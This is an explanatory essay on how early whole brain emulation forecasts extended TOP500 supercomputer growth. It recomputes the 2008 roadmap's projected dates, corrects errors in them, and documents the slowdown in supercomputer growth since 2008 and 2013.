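# Slower supercomputer growth and the dates projected for whole brain emulation

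## Why were brain emulation dates tied to supercomputers?

Whole brain emulation is the idea of copying a particular brain into a computer. A scanner would record the brain's structure in fine detail, and software would turn the scan into a model that behaves as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Between about 1999 and 2010, several authors estimated when it would become possible. They worked out how many calculations per second a model of a human brain would need, then extended the growth of the world's fastest computers to find the year they would reach that speed. Those computers have since improved more slowly than the authors assumed, so the dates need another look.

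### Emulation and simulation

The usual account of the technology comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. First, researchers must preserve a brain, slice it and image it finely enough to see the cells and their connections. Software must then trace the cells through the images and work out how each one behaves. Finally, a computer has to run the resulting model, and supercomputers matter mostly for this step.

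Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis was that a brain can be emulated without understanding how it produces thought. A complete enough database of its small parts, plus the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, should be enough. This is attractive because neuroscience is a long way from a theory of the whole brain. But without a theory that would let it skip some parts, the computer has to simulate every one, which takes a lot of computing power.

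A brain simulation is less ambitious than an emulation. It is a computer model of neural tissue with plausible general statistics, such as the number of neurons and the density of connections between them, but it isn't a copy of an individual brain. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, an emulation has all the relevant properties of the original, while a simulation has only some of them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

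The distinction matters for dates because the human-scale models run on supercomputers so far are simulations. Zanichelli and colleagues describe them as feasibility tests. They can show that a machine can handle a workload of roughly the right size, but they don't involve scanning anyone's brain.

### How people measure supercomputers

Computer speed in this field is measured in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* specifies that the numbers must be 64 bits long, enough for about sixteen significant digits. A gigaflops is 10^9 FLOPS, a teraflops 10^12, a petaflops 10^15 and an exaflops 10^18.

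The same machine reaches very different speeds on different programs, so a fair comparison needs a fixed task. For supercomputers, that task is LINPACK, a benchmark that times the solution of a large set of linear equations. It began as an appendix to the 1979 manual for a software package of the same name, which listed timings for 23 computers so that users could estimate how long their own problems would take. In the current version, HPL, a machine's owner can choose the size of the problem. Solving n equations in n unknowns by the prescribed method takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and dividing that count by the running time gives the speed. For example, ten million equations take about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, so a computer that solves them in 11 minutes runs at roughly one exaflops.

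According to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, supercomputer owners may not use faster multiplication methods that need fewer operations, or compute at lower precision and refine the answer afterwards. These rules make results from different decades comparable. An important caveat for brain models, from the same page, is that LINPACK is a very regular problem on which computers do unusually well, and that no single number can reflect a machine's overall performance.

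The TOP500 lists the 500 computers with the best LINPACK results among those that owners have submitted. It has appeared twice a year since 1993, now every June and November. Erich Strohmaier, who founded it with Hans Meuer at the University of Mannheim, recounted its history in *TOP500 List’s Twice-Yearly Snapshots of World’s Fastest Supercomputers Develop Into Big Picture* (2003). During the 1980s, the Mannheim group counted vector computers, specialised machines that were then the fastest available. By the early 1990s, too many other designs were competing for that to work, and any fixed speed threshold would have gone out of date within a few years. Ranking the fastest 500 solved both problems. The group chose that number because its earlier market surveys had found between 500 and 1,000 major vector systems worldwide.

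The first supercomputer to lead the TOP500 list was a CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had 1,024 processors and ran at 59.7 gigaflops, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. In November 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen led the list at 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). LineShine is about 37 million times as fast as the CM-5.

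The project's standard chart plots the speed of the fastest machine, the speed of the machine in 500th place, and the combined speed of all 500. On the November 2026 list, the 500th machine ran at 2.857 petaflops and the combined speed was 19.57 exaflops, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news article about the ranking. The curve for the fastest machine moves in jumps, because a single purchase can double it, and it may then stay flat for years. The other two are much smoother because they depend on hundreds of purchases. A forecaster has to pick one curve, and the choice matters because the fastest machine, LineShine, is about 770 times as fast as the one in 500th place.

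All three curves use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each step up multiplies the speed by ten. Steady percentage growth makes a straight line on this axis. KTH's *top500 list a brief introduction* (2019) describes the roughly straight line on the TOP500 chart as the sign of exponential growth. A straight line is easy to extend with a ruler.

Sandberg and Bostrom describe the slope of the line by its decade time, the number of years a quantity takes to grow tenfold. ("Decade" here means a factor of ten, not ten years.) With a decade time of D years, a quantity multiplies by 10^(1/D) each year and doubles every 0.30 × D years. They fitted a decade time of 3.7 years to the TOP500 machines of 1993 to 2008, which means growth of about 86% a year, or a doubling every 13 to 14 months.

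For comparison, Moore's law in the form that Strohmaier uses, a doubling every 18 months, gives a tenfold increase every 5 years. Supercomputer performance grew faster than that because builders bought faster processors and also put more of them in each machine.

### From a level of detail to a date

How much computing a brain needs depends on how much of it the model has to include, and nobody knows the answer to that. Sandberg and Bostrom organised the possibilities into eleven emulation levels, adapting a scale by the workshop participant John Fiala. Level 1 treats the brain as a few hundred large modules, and level 11 goes down to quantum interactions in and between molecules. Three levels in the middle matter most:

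- Level 4, spiking neurons. The model tracks when each neuron fires and how strong each connection is.
- Level 5, electrophysiology. The model divides each neuron into many small compartments and tracks the voltages, currents and ion channels in each.
- Level 6, the metabolome. The model adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in every compartment.

An informal poll at the workshop put the necessary detail in this range. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suggested that the first emulations might need some detail from level 8 or 9, down to the states of protein complexes.

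The whole scale assumes that the brain has scale separation, meaning that there is some level of detail below which the rest makes no practical difference. Ordinary computers have this property. A programmer can predict what a program will do without following individual electrons, because the small-scale physics hardly affects the logic. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies affect the larger flow. If the brain lacks it too, Sandberg and Bostrom concede, whole brain emulation is infeasible however powerful the hardware.

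Going down a level is expensive because the costs multiply. The computing requirement is the number of things to track, times the operations needed to update each one, times the number of updates per second. Finer models raise all three. Between levels 4 and 6, the entries in Sandberg and Bostrom's table go from 10^15 connections to 10^18 chemical quantities, from 10 operations per update to 1,000, and from 1,000 updates a second to 10,000. Together that makes level 6 a million times as demanding as level 4. (Their printed totals differ by ten million, because the level 4 total is ten times smaller than its own entries imply.)

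Once there is a requirement, the rest of the projection is short. It takes four ingredients: the requirement in FLOPS, a starting machine with a known speed and year, a growth rate, and the assumption that the growth rate holds. The date is then

year = starting year + D × log₁₀(requirement ÷ starting speed).

The base-10 logarithm of the required speed divided by the current speed gives the number of tenfold increases needed. Multiplying that number by the time each increase takes gives the wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brain model needs 10^20 FLOPS, that the best computer in 2010 delivers 10^15, and that speed grows tenfold every 4 years. Five tenfold increases would take 20 years, so supercomputers would reach the required speed in 2030.

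Changing one input at a time shows how sensitive the projected date is to each. If the true requirement is ten times larger, the date moves 4 years later, to 2034. If the project can only get a machine a hundred times slower than the best, the date moves 8 years later, to 2038. If a tenfold increase in computing power takes 8 years instead of 4, the date moves 20 years later, to 2050. An error in the requirement or the starting machine adds a fixed number of years, but an error in the growth rate multiplies the whole wait, so it delays the date more for more detailed models, which have longer waits.

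Sandberg and Bostrom argued that exact numbers were unnecessary because, by their reckoning, a tenfold increase in complexity added only about five years to the projected date. That is reasonable, but only as long as supercomputer performance keeps growing at the rate they assumed.

The requirement is normally for a model that runs in real time, simulating one second of brain activity per second of computing. An emulation that ran at a tenth of that speed would need a tenth of the FLOPS and could arrive sooner, by however long supercomputers take to become ten times faster. Some projections also estimate when a fixed budget, such as a million dollars, will buy enough speed. They use the same arithmetic, with FLOPS per dollar in place of FLOPS.

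In every version, the result is the earliest year in which the hardware would suffice. It doesn't allow for a late scan or incorrect models of neurons.

### Why forecasters chose supercomputers

Sandberg and Bostrom also used records for ordinary computers, which go back further, as a cautious alternative to supercomputers. Ordinary computers gave later dates because their speed per dollar was growing more slowly, taking 5.6 years or a little more, depending on the measure, to increase tenfold. Sandberg and Bostrom regarded them as a lower bound, because a desktop machine of 2008 did few things in parallel and its manufacturer was not aiming for the greatest possible speed. A brain model, with its billions of neurons all active at once, looked like a task that would split well across a supercomputer's many processors.

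Supercomputer performance had also grown very steadily. In 2003 Strohmaier called the growth "rather smooth and predictable", fitted exponential curves to ten years of lists, and extended them to predict a petaflops machine towards the end of the decade. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, passed one petaflops in 2008. The emulation forecasts used the same method and were written just after this prediction had come true.

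Strohmaier's forecast was a much easier test, however, because it looked ahead by well under ten years. Going from Roadrunner to Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 6 requires a further ten-billion-fold increase, which would take 37 years at the old rate, and that rate was based on 15 years of data. Sandberg and Bostrom credited the TOP500 trend with reliable short-term predictions, but the long projections needed a stronger claim than that.

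Access also mattered, because a forecast based on the world's fastest computers is of little use if a brain project can't use them. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a TOP500 machine was "very likely" to be available, since emulation would be a major research undertaking, several leading machines had already run neuroscience models, and other projects could share the cost. They estimated that the computer in 500th place cost around $10 million. Their guess about access seems reasonable, but the list doesn't include prices. Performance on the list grows both because computing gets cheaper and because buyers spend more, and a project with a fixed budget benefits only from cheaper computing.

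Sandberg and Bostrom considered a more direct method: plotting the size and detail of actual brain models over the years and extending that trend. They found too little to plot, because large models had only recently become practical, and existing models differed so much in design that a trend through them would have meant little. So they assumed that models would grow with computer power alone and ignored any improvement in algorithms, which they regarded as the conservative choice.

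They also expected computing to be one of the last obstacles. They thought the most likely constraints on large-scale models were the computing power to run them in real time and the money for large automated scanning facilities. They expected the necessary microscopes to need only modest improvement, and models of neurons to advance at about their usual pace. Anyone who agreed had good reason to use the date when a fast enough computer would arrive as a rough date for the emulation itself.

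## Which emulation dates rested on pre-2010 supercomputer growth?

Two sets of dates came directly from the TOP500 trend. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave two dates for each level of emulation, and the earlier one assumed that supercomputer performance would keep growing as it had since 1993. An IBM-led team made the same assumption in 2009 when it projected that the whole human cortex would be simulated in 2019. European brain modellers had similar hopes, but their models needed more computing power than the trend would provide in time. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec based their dates mostly on the falling price of ordinary computing.

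### The dates in the 2008 roadmap

The roadmap was the field's reference document for about fifteen years, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the first year in which a model of a human brain could run in real time. They made one set of estimates using the growth rate of supercomputers and another using that of commodity computers, the ordinary machines anyone can buy.

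| Emulation level | FLOPS required | Supercomputer date | Commodity computer date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6, metabolome | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7, proteome (adds proteins) | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8, states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |

The choice of growth rate changes the projected date by 23 years at level 4 and 43 years at level 6. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough. This is their main conclusion about timing, and it depends on the TOP500 supercomputer trend, because the commodity date for level 5 is 2068.

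They also estimated when enough memory would be available, assuming that memory per dollar grows tenfold every 4.8 years. A million dollars would buy enough for level 4 or 5 by 2019 and for level 6 by 2029. They therefore expected memory for levels 5 and 6 to be ready well before the processors.

Projected dates are earlier for smaller brains. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so if the computation required grows in proportion to synapses, a mouse model needs three fewer tenfold increases in computer speed. It would arrive 11 years before a human model at the supercomputer rate, which puts a level 5 mouse in 2022, and 19 years before at the commodity rate. A macaque has 14% as many synapses as a human, so its supercomputer dates are only about three years earlier than the human ones. Slower growth therefore delays the human model and lengthens the wait between the first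 mouse model and the first human one.

### How the roadmap's formulas work

For commodity computers, Sandberg and Bostrom started from historical data on prices and speeds, adjusted for inflation. The data measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years. Brain models need floating-point operations, though, and these had grown slightly more slowly than instructions. Their formula allows for this with an exponent of 0.88:

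megaflops per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (t − 2007) ÷ 5.6)

Here t is the year, and a megaflops is a million FLOPS. Dividing 5.6 by 0.88 gives a decade time (the time to grow tenfold) of 6.4 years for floating-point speed.

The level 4 date, for example, starts from the 2.33 teraflops that a million dollars bought in 2007. Level 4 needs 10^18 FLOPS, about 430,000 times as much, which is 5.63 tenfold increases. At 6.36 years per tenfold increase (the unrounded rate), this takes 35.8 years, until late 2042. The same calculation reproduces every commodity date in the table if one drops the fraction of a year instead of rounding.

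The commodity dates are less precise than they look. Sandberg and Bostrom thought MIPS per dollar could take anywhere from 3.5 to 8.7 years to grow tenfold. With those limits, the formula gives 2057 or 2131 for level 6. They also fitted LINPACK speed per dollar directly, from sparser data, and found that it grew tenfold every 7.7 years, which would put level 4 in 2050.

For supercomputers they wrote two formulas. One follows the machine in 500th place on the TOP500:

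FLOPS = 8.996 × 10^6 × 10^((t − 2008) ÷ 3.92)

The unit here must be a mistake, because nine million FLOPS of commodity computing would have cost about four dollars in 2007. Nine million megaflops, or 9 teraflops, is a sensible speed for a machine estimated to cost around $10 million.

The other formula is for the price of supercomputing:

megaflops per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008) ÷ 3.7)

The projection starts from Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008, which ran at 1.026 petaflops and cost about $100 million. The paper's main text gives the time for a tenfold improvement as 3.7 years for supercomputer price-performance, 3.9 years for supercomputer power and 6.4 years for commodity computers.

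The 3.7 may be unreliable as a growth rate for FLOPS per dollar, because it is the growth rate of speed on the TOP500. Using it this way assumes that the machines cost the same throughout.

### The $1 million label is wrong

The roadmap labels both columns of dates "$1 million", which is wrong for supercomputers. The label is correct for commodity computers, as the calculation for level 4 shows.

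At Roadrunner's price, a million dollars bought 10.26 teraflops in 2008. Reaching 10^18 FLOPS for the same money requires 4.99 tenfold increases, which take 18.5 years at 3.7 years each. The date should therefore be 2026, but the printed date is 2019.

The projection gives 2019 only if it starts from the whole of Roadrunner, at 1.026 petaflops. Reaching 10^18 FLOPS from there takes 2.99 tenfold increases, or 11.1 years. The same starting point reproduces every other date in the supercomputer column, so those dates are for a machine costing about $100 million. A budget a hundred times smaller would require two more tenfold increases, adding 7.4 years at every level.

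Another entry in the roadmap points the same way. Level 3, a coarser model that needs 10^15 FLOPS, has a supercomputer date of 2008, and the footnote to that date cites Roadrunner itself. (The footnote gives Roadrunner's speed as 1.7 petaflops. Starting from that figure would move the dates by less than a year.)

The error gets worse for larger budgets. For a "Manhattan project" with a billion dollars, Sandberg and Bostrom subtracted 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates, because a billion is a thousand times a million. This put level 4 in 2008. But at Roadrunner's price, a billion dollars in 2008 would have bought about 10 petaflops, 1% of what level 4 needs. A billion dollars is ten times the cost of Roadrunner, so the right correction is 3.7 years, which moves the date to 2015.

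The table below applies the roadmap's own formulas to three kinds of machine.

| Emulation level | Roadrunner's successors, about $100 million (the printed dates) | $1 million at Roadrunner's price | 500th-fastest machine, about $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2019 | 2026 | 2027 |
| 5 | 2033 | 2041 | 2043 |
| 6 | 2044 | 2052 | 2055 |
| 7 | 2048 | 2056 | 2059 |
| 8 | 2052 | 2059 | 2063 |

Spending $10 million on the 500th-fastest machine gives later dates than spending $1 million at Roadrunner's price, because Roadrunner delivered about ten times as many FLOPS per dollar as the roadmap's figures imply for the machine in 500th place. Sandberg and Bostrom recognised that prices varied this much, citing a small cluster called Microwulf at $48 per gigaflops and a Sun mainframe at more than $496. They put the uncertainty in their price formula at a factor of ten or more. Each tenfold change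 in price moves the dates by 3.7 years.

There doesn't seem to be a published erratum. The printed dates are still usable if read as dates for the world's leading supercomputer, not for hardware costing a million dollars. Even with the correction, a million dollars buys enough computing power for level 5 in 2041, so the conclusion about mid-century still holds.

The computing requirements also contain slips. The entries for level 4 multiply to 10^19 FLOPS, not the printed 10^18, and correcting this would move its date from 2019 to 2022. For level 5, the roadmap specifies 1,000 operations per millisecond for each of 10^15 compartments. Taken literally, that makes 10^21 FLOPS instead of 10^22 and moves the date from 2033 to 2030. Neither change is large for this subject, but together they halve the wait between levels 4 and 5, from about 15 years to about 7.

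*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) kept the roadmap's computing requirements but not its supercomputer trend. Its program generated 100,000 random scenarios, each with a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a curve for computing per dollar that eventually levelled off, and random dates for progress in scanning and neuroscience. If emulation arrives at all, the model gives it a 50% chance of doing so before 2064.

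### What could have stopped the trend

Sandberg and Bostrom saw that the supercomputer trend might not last. Part of the growth came from adding processors, and they warned that the electricity, cooling and floor space these need might soon limit further growth.

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" also cited a 2004 study by Erik DeBenedictis of how far existing technology could go. DeBenedictis identified heat as the main problem for massively parallel computers beyond the next 10 to 20 years, and he expected performance after 2016 to end up between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPS. Level 4 is at the bottom of that range, and level 5, at 10^22, is ten times the top. The 2033 date and all later dates in the supercomputer column therefore depended on better technology than DeBenedictis had studied.

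Sandberg and Bostrom listed possible replacements, including superconducting circuits, optical computing and molecular electronics, though none was close to running a supercomputer. They were optimistic because computing had already moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits without interrupting its stable growth, and because companies with a lot of money at stake would pay for the next transition. They thought growth was more likely to end for commercial reasons, such as weaker demand or more expensive chip factories.

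That argument seems hasty when applied to supercomputers, because the trend Sandberg and Bostrom extended began only in 1993 and so included neither of those transitions. The longer history covers single computers, which had improved at closer to the commodity rate. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves noted that better chips may not translate directly into better supercomputers.

The price formula would give dates about ten years earlier if a brain model could run efficiently on consumer graphics chips. Some people at the time put the price of these chips at around $0.20 per gigaflops, nearly 500 times cheaper than Roadrunner. The roadmap mentions this possibility in a footnote but doesn't include it in the dates.

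### IBM's 2019 date

In November 2009, researchers from IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory presented a simulation with 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses in the paper "The Cat is Out of the Bag". That is more than a cat's cortex has, according to Modha (2009), a co-author. They ran the simulation on Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors, 144 terabytes of memory and a speed of 0.5 petaflops.

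The model was a brain simulation, not an emulation. Each neuron was a single compartment with simplified equations, roughly level 4, and the connections followed general statistics from mammalian cortex instead of a scan of one animal. The model reproduced some patterns of activity seen in real brains, such as waves spreading through the layers of the cortex after a stimulus. Modha wrote that neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a system that thinks.

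The team estimated that a human-scale version would need about 4 petabytes of memory, and more than an exaflops to run in real time. Simple scaling gives nearly the same figures. The simulation was 4.5% of the size of a human cortex and ran at 1/83 of real time, so a full-size, real-time version would have to be about 22 times as large and 83 times as fast. Multiplying 0.5 petaflops by 22 and by 83 gives about 0.9 exaflops. Multiplying the simulation's memory by 22 gives about 3.2 petabytes.

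The 4.5% must refer to synapses. TechNewsWorld put the human cortex at 22 billion neurons and 220 trillion synapses. By those figures, the model had about 4% of the synapses but 7% of the neurons. Counting synapses is reasonable, since they account for most of the memory and much of the computation.

The slowdown factor of 83 may be a favourable case. Elsewhere on the same page, Modha says the cat-scale model ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. At a factor of 1,000, a human cortex would need about 11 exaflops, which would add nearly four years at the old rate of growth. The team also used "real time" rather loosely in its publicity. Berkeley Lab (2009) described the 2009 run itself as "near real-time".

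Modha and colleagues projected the date by extending the three lines on the TOP500 chart ten years, to 2019. Berkeley Lab put the requirement at a thousand times the power of the fastest computer then running. A thousandfold increase in ten years means a tenfold increase every 3.3 years. The roadmap's slightly slower rate, tenfold every 3.7 years, would have given 2020. Modha wrote only that a human-scale simulation "may become possible" in 2019, but Gizmodo quoted him as saying, "This is not just possible, it's inevitable."

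The group had simulated 50 billion synapses in December 2006, and that number grew about 170-fold in three years, much faster than TOP500 performance. But the memory of the computers it used grew 144-fold over the same period, from 1 terabyte to 144, because the group moved from a small IBM machine to one of the largest in the world, which a project can do only once. The later model also ran more slowly, at 1/83 of real time at best compared with 1/10 in 2006, although it updated its neurons ten times as often.

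IBM's date agrees with the roadmap's date for level 4, but this is weak confirmation because both forecasts extended the same TOP500 trend. Their agreement on the computing requirement, 10^18 FLOPS, is stronger confirmation because they used different methods. Sandberg and Bostrom counted connections and guessed the computation needed for each, while the IBM team scaled up a program it had run. The match is still loose, since IBM's figure is for the cortex alone and the roadmap's is for the whole brain.

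Other simulations listed in the roadmap allow the same kind of check. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, on 27 processors. To save memory, the program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them. Simulating one second of activity took about seven weeks. If each processor performed one operation per clock tick, running that model in real time would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOPS, close to the figure for level 4.

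For level 5, the nearest comparison is a 2006 model by Djurfeldt and colleagues. It had 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses, and ran about 6,000 times slower than real time on 11.5 teraflops. Scaling it to a human brain gives 3 × 10^20 FLOPS by number of neurons or 6 × 10^21 by number of synapses. Both are below the roadmap's 10^22, but the model was also much coarser, with six compartments per neuron compared with the roadmap's 10,000. These checks suggest that the roadmap's requirements for levels 4 and 5 were about right for the software of the time, but they can't show that either level is detailed enough for an emulation.

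### European plans for an exascale brain model

Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, said in 2009 that a model of a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2012, the Human Brain Project, a large European programme he later led, planned to use an exascale machine, which it expected around 2020.

This was a harder target than IBM's, because Markram's neurons had realistic shapes with many compartments, as at level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 2006 model of his with 10,000 neurons and 10^8 synapses, run on a computer with a peak speed of 22.4 teraflops. A human brain has about ten million times as many neurons and synapses, so a computer scaled up to match would need a peak speed of about 200 exaflops. This assumes the 2006 model ran in real time, since the roadmap doesn't give its speed. On the old trend, the fastest supercomputer would reach 200 exaflops in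 2027.

Ten years was therefore optimistic even if supercomputer performance had kept growing at its earlier rate. An exascale machine could have run a model of this type only if the software became far more efficient or the model ran much slower than real time. The roadmap's estimate for level 5 is even higher, at 10,000 exaflops.

The supercomputing community encouraged the link between exascale computing and the brain. Computer Weekly's *Supercomputers will reach 'exascale' speeds within decade* reported that Hans Meuer, co-founder of the TOP500, told a meeting at the House of Lords that exascale computers would arrive by 2019. The article said that speed would be enough to simulate a human brain. By the roadmap's numbers, it is enough for a level 4 emulation but not for any finer level.

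### Kurzweil and Moravec

In 1999 Kurzweil put the requirement at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, a fiftieth of the roadmap's figure for level 4. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On the old trend, the fastest supercomputer would pass his figure in 2012, so supercomputer speed could hardly have been the limiting factor for a date in the late 2020s.

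Kurzweil's best-known date is 2029. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked him how long a functioning artificial brain would take, he replied, "I've consistently said 2029." His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gives 2029 as the date by which a computer will pass the Turing test, meaning that its conversation will be indistinguishable from a person's. Passing the test doesn't require copying anyone's brain, and Kurzweil expected engineers to learn the brain's principles of operation and build a machine that used them, so 2029 is not strictly a date for whole brain emulation.

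AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, summarizes the book's hardware projections in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In those projections, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. If one calculation counts as one floating-point operation, reaching the first figure from the roadmap's 2007 commodity price requires a tenfold increase about every 3.3 years, roughly twice as fast as the roadmap's commodity rate. Getting from the first figure to the second requires a tenfold increase about every year and a half.

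Kurzweil assumed that growth would speed up, but his data don't require this. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted a steady exponential to the figures in his 1999 book and got a tenfold increase every 6.7 years. His 2029 date depends on the price of computing and on how fast people learn how the brain works, so a slowdown in supercomputers is only indirect evidence against it. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and expected the software to be ready in time because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of scan databases were both doubling every year. AI Impacts points out that he never put this progress on the same scale as progress in hardware, so the argument doesn't establish that the software will arrive by 2029.

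The TOP500 trend has little bearing on Moravec's forecast, because he expected ordinary computers to provide the computing power. He worked out how much computing would do the job of the retina, then scaled up to the whole brain to reach an estimate of 100 million MIPS.

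## How much has supercomputer growth slowed, and since when?

Supercomputer performance now takes nearly twice as long to grow tenfold as it did when Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap. The 500th-ranked machine on the TOP500 list began to fall behind its earlier growth trend in June 2008, and the combined performance of all 500 machines did so in June 2013. Growth in the speed of the fastest machine has also slowed since 2013, but that speed rises in jumps, so its growth rate depends heavily on the years compared.

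Calculating a decade time takes only two lists:

decade time = years between the lists ÷ log₁₀(later speed ÷ earlier speed)

The combined performance rose from 250 petaflops in November 2013 to 18.74 exaflops in June 2026, a 75-fold increase in 12.6 years. The base-10 logarithm of 75 is 1.87, so each tenfold increase took 12.6 ÷ 1.87 = 6.7 years. The table uses the same calculation for all three curves.

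| Curve | Period | Speed at start | Speed at end | Decade time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500th machine | June 1993 to June 2008 | 422 megaflops | 9 teraflops | 3.5 |
| 500th machine | June 2008 to June 2018 | 9 teraflops | 716 teraflops | 5.3 |
| 500th machine | June 2018 to June 2026 | 716 teraflops | 2.66 petaflops | 14.0 |
| List total | June 1993 to November 2013 | 1.17 teraflops | 250 petaflops | 3.8 |
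| List total | November 2013 to June 2018 | 250 petaflops | 1.21 exaflops | 6.7 |
| List total | June 2018 to June 2026 | 1.21 exaflops | 18.74 exaflops | 6.7 |
| Fastest machine | June 1993 to June 2008 | 59.7 gigaflops | 1.026 petaflops | 3.5 |
| Fastest machine | June 2008 to June 2013 | 1.026 petaflops | 33.86 petaflops | 3.3 |
| Fastest machine | June 2013 to June 2026 | 33.86 petaflops | 2.198 exaflops | 7.2 |

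The speeds for 1993 and June 2018 come from Strohmaier's (2018) slides, *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*, and those for June 2026 from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The 2013 speeds are from The Register's *Supercomputing speed growth hits 'historical low' in new TOP500 list*. The 2008 speed for the 500th machine is the starting value in Sandberg and Bostrom's formula, with the unit corrected.

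### The 500th machine slowed first

Comparing two lists can mislead if either is unusual, so curves fitted to many lists are helpful. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) fitted such curves to 22 years of data in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*. Until 2008, performance grew by a factor of 1.91 a year for the fastest machine, the 500th machine and the average of all 500. That is tenfold growth every 3.6 years, so the roadmap's figure of 3.7 years was a fair, perhaps slightly cautious, reading of the trend.

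After 2008 the performance of the 500th-ranked machine grew by a factor of only 1.55 a year, down from 1.91. Over 11 years, the earlier rate gives a factor of about 1,230 and the later rate about 124. Strohmaier and colleagues rounded these to 1,000 and 100 and called the impact "quite profound". The new rate was slightly below Moore's law, which they put at a factor of 1.59 a year.

When Strohmaier presented the June 2019 list, he called the slowdown "a real clean break", with a stable exponential rate on each side (The Next Platform, 2019). This makes random variation an unlikely explanation, because a run of poor years would have left the later points scattered around the old line, but they followed a new line with a lower slope.

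Sandberg and Bostrom fitted the trend for their emulation forecasts to data that ran to 2008, almost exactly when part of that trend ended. Modha's team extended the same trend lines in November 2009, more than a year after the slowdown began. Neither group could easily have known about it. According to The Next Platform, the 500th machine missed its expected speed only very slightly in June 2008, and the flattening became apparent over the following years. Even Horst Simon, one of the list's editors, told TOP500 in a 2015 interview that he first became convinced of a slowdown in 2012.

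The 500th machine's growth has since slowed again, and by more than before. Its performance rose from 716 teraflops in June 2018 to 2.66 petaflops in June 2026, less than a fourfold increase in eight years. At that rate a tenfold increase takes 14 years, four times as long as before 2008. Growth has been no faster recently. The 500th machine ran at 2.13 petaflops in June 2024, according to the blog post *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), and at 2.857 petaflops in November 2026, which is growth of about 13% a year.

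The second slowdown is harder to interpret than the first. The speed of the 500th machine is an entry threshold, which depends on both how many owners of mid-sized machines submit results and how fast those machines are. If many owners stopped submitting, the threshold would rise more slowly even if they kept buying machines at the same pace. The figure of 14 years is therefore a poor guide to the progress of computing in general. But it does mean that the roadmap's formula for a $10 million machine, which was based on the 500th place, has become less accurate than its formula for leading machines.

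### The list total followed in 2013

The combined performance kept growing at its old rate for five years after growth in the 500th machine's performance had slowed, because a few very large machines make up much of the total. The list's compilers, quoted by The Register, explained in 2014 that very large installations up to June 2013 had "counteracted the reduced growth rate at the bottom of the list". New machines of that size then became scarce. On the June 2014 list, the top nine machines were the same as six months earlier, and the total had risen by less than 10%, from 250 to 274 petaflops.

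According to The Next Platform, Strohmaier thought growth slowed later among the largest machines because government laboratories, which have fairly stable annual budgets, responded to disappointing new hardware by saving for an extra year or two and then buying a proportionally larger machine. This kept the total growing for a while, but by 2013 the laboratories could not lengthen the time between purchases any further.

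The Register's article also put growth in overall supercomputing speeds at 55% a year, down from 90% between 1994 and 2008. The 55% matches the rate that Strohmaier and colleagues found for the 500th machine alone. The list's total speed was growing much more slowly at the time, rising from 250 to 274 petaflops, which works out at about 17% a year.

Growth then partly recovered. TOP500's *Highlights* (2015) described the growth rate as recovering after historically low values in the previous three years. However, only three of the ten fastest machines were new or upgraded that year, and six dated from 2011 or 2012.

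Growth recovered, but to a lower rate than before. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, noted that since about 2013 the total had been growing more slowly than both Moore's law and its own historical rate. Strohmaier's slides from June 2018 date the slowdown in the total to June 2013 and give 11, 15 and 20 years as times for a thousandfold increase. The 15-year figure matches Moore's law, and the 11- and 20-year figures appear to be for the TOP500 before and after the slowdown. A thousandfold increase in 20 years means a tenfold increase every 6.7 years.

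Eight more years of lists have confirmed that estimate. The total grew at a rate of tenfold every 6.7 years between November 2013 and June 2018, and at the same rate between June 2018 and June 2026. From November 2013 to November 2026, when the total was 19.57 exaflops, the rate was tenfold every 6.9 years. About 6.8 years is a reasonable single figure for the period since growth slowed. Annual growth fell from about 83% to about 40%, and the doubling time rose from 14 months to two years.

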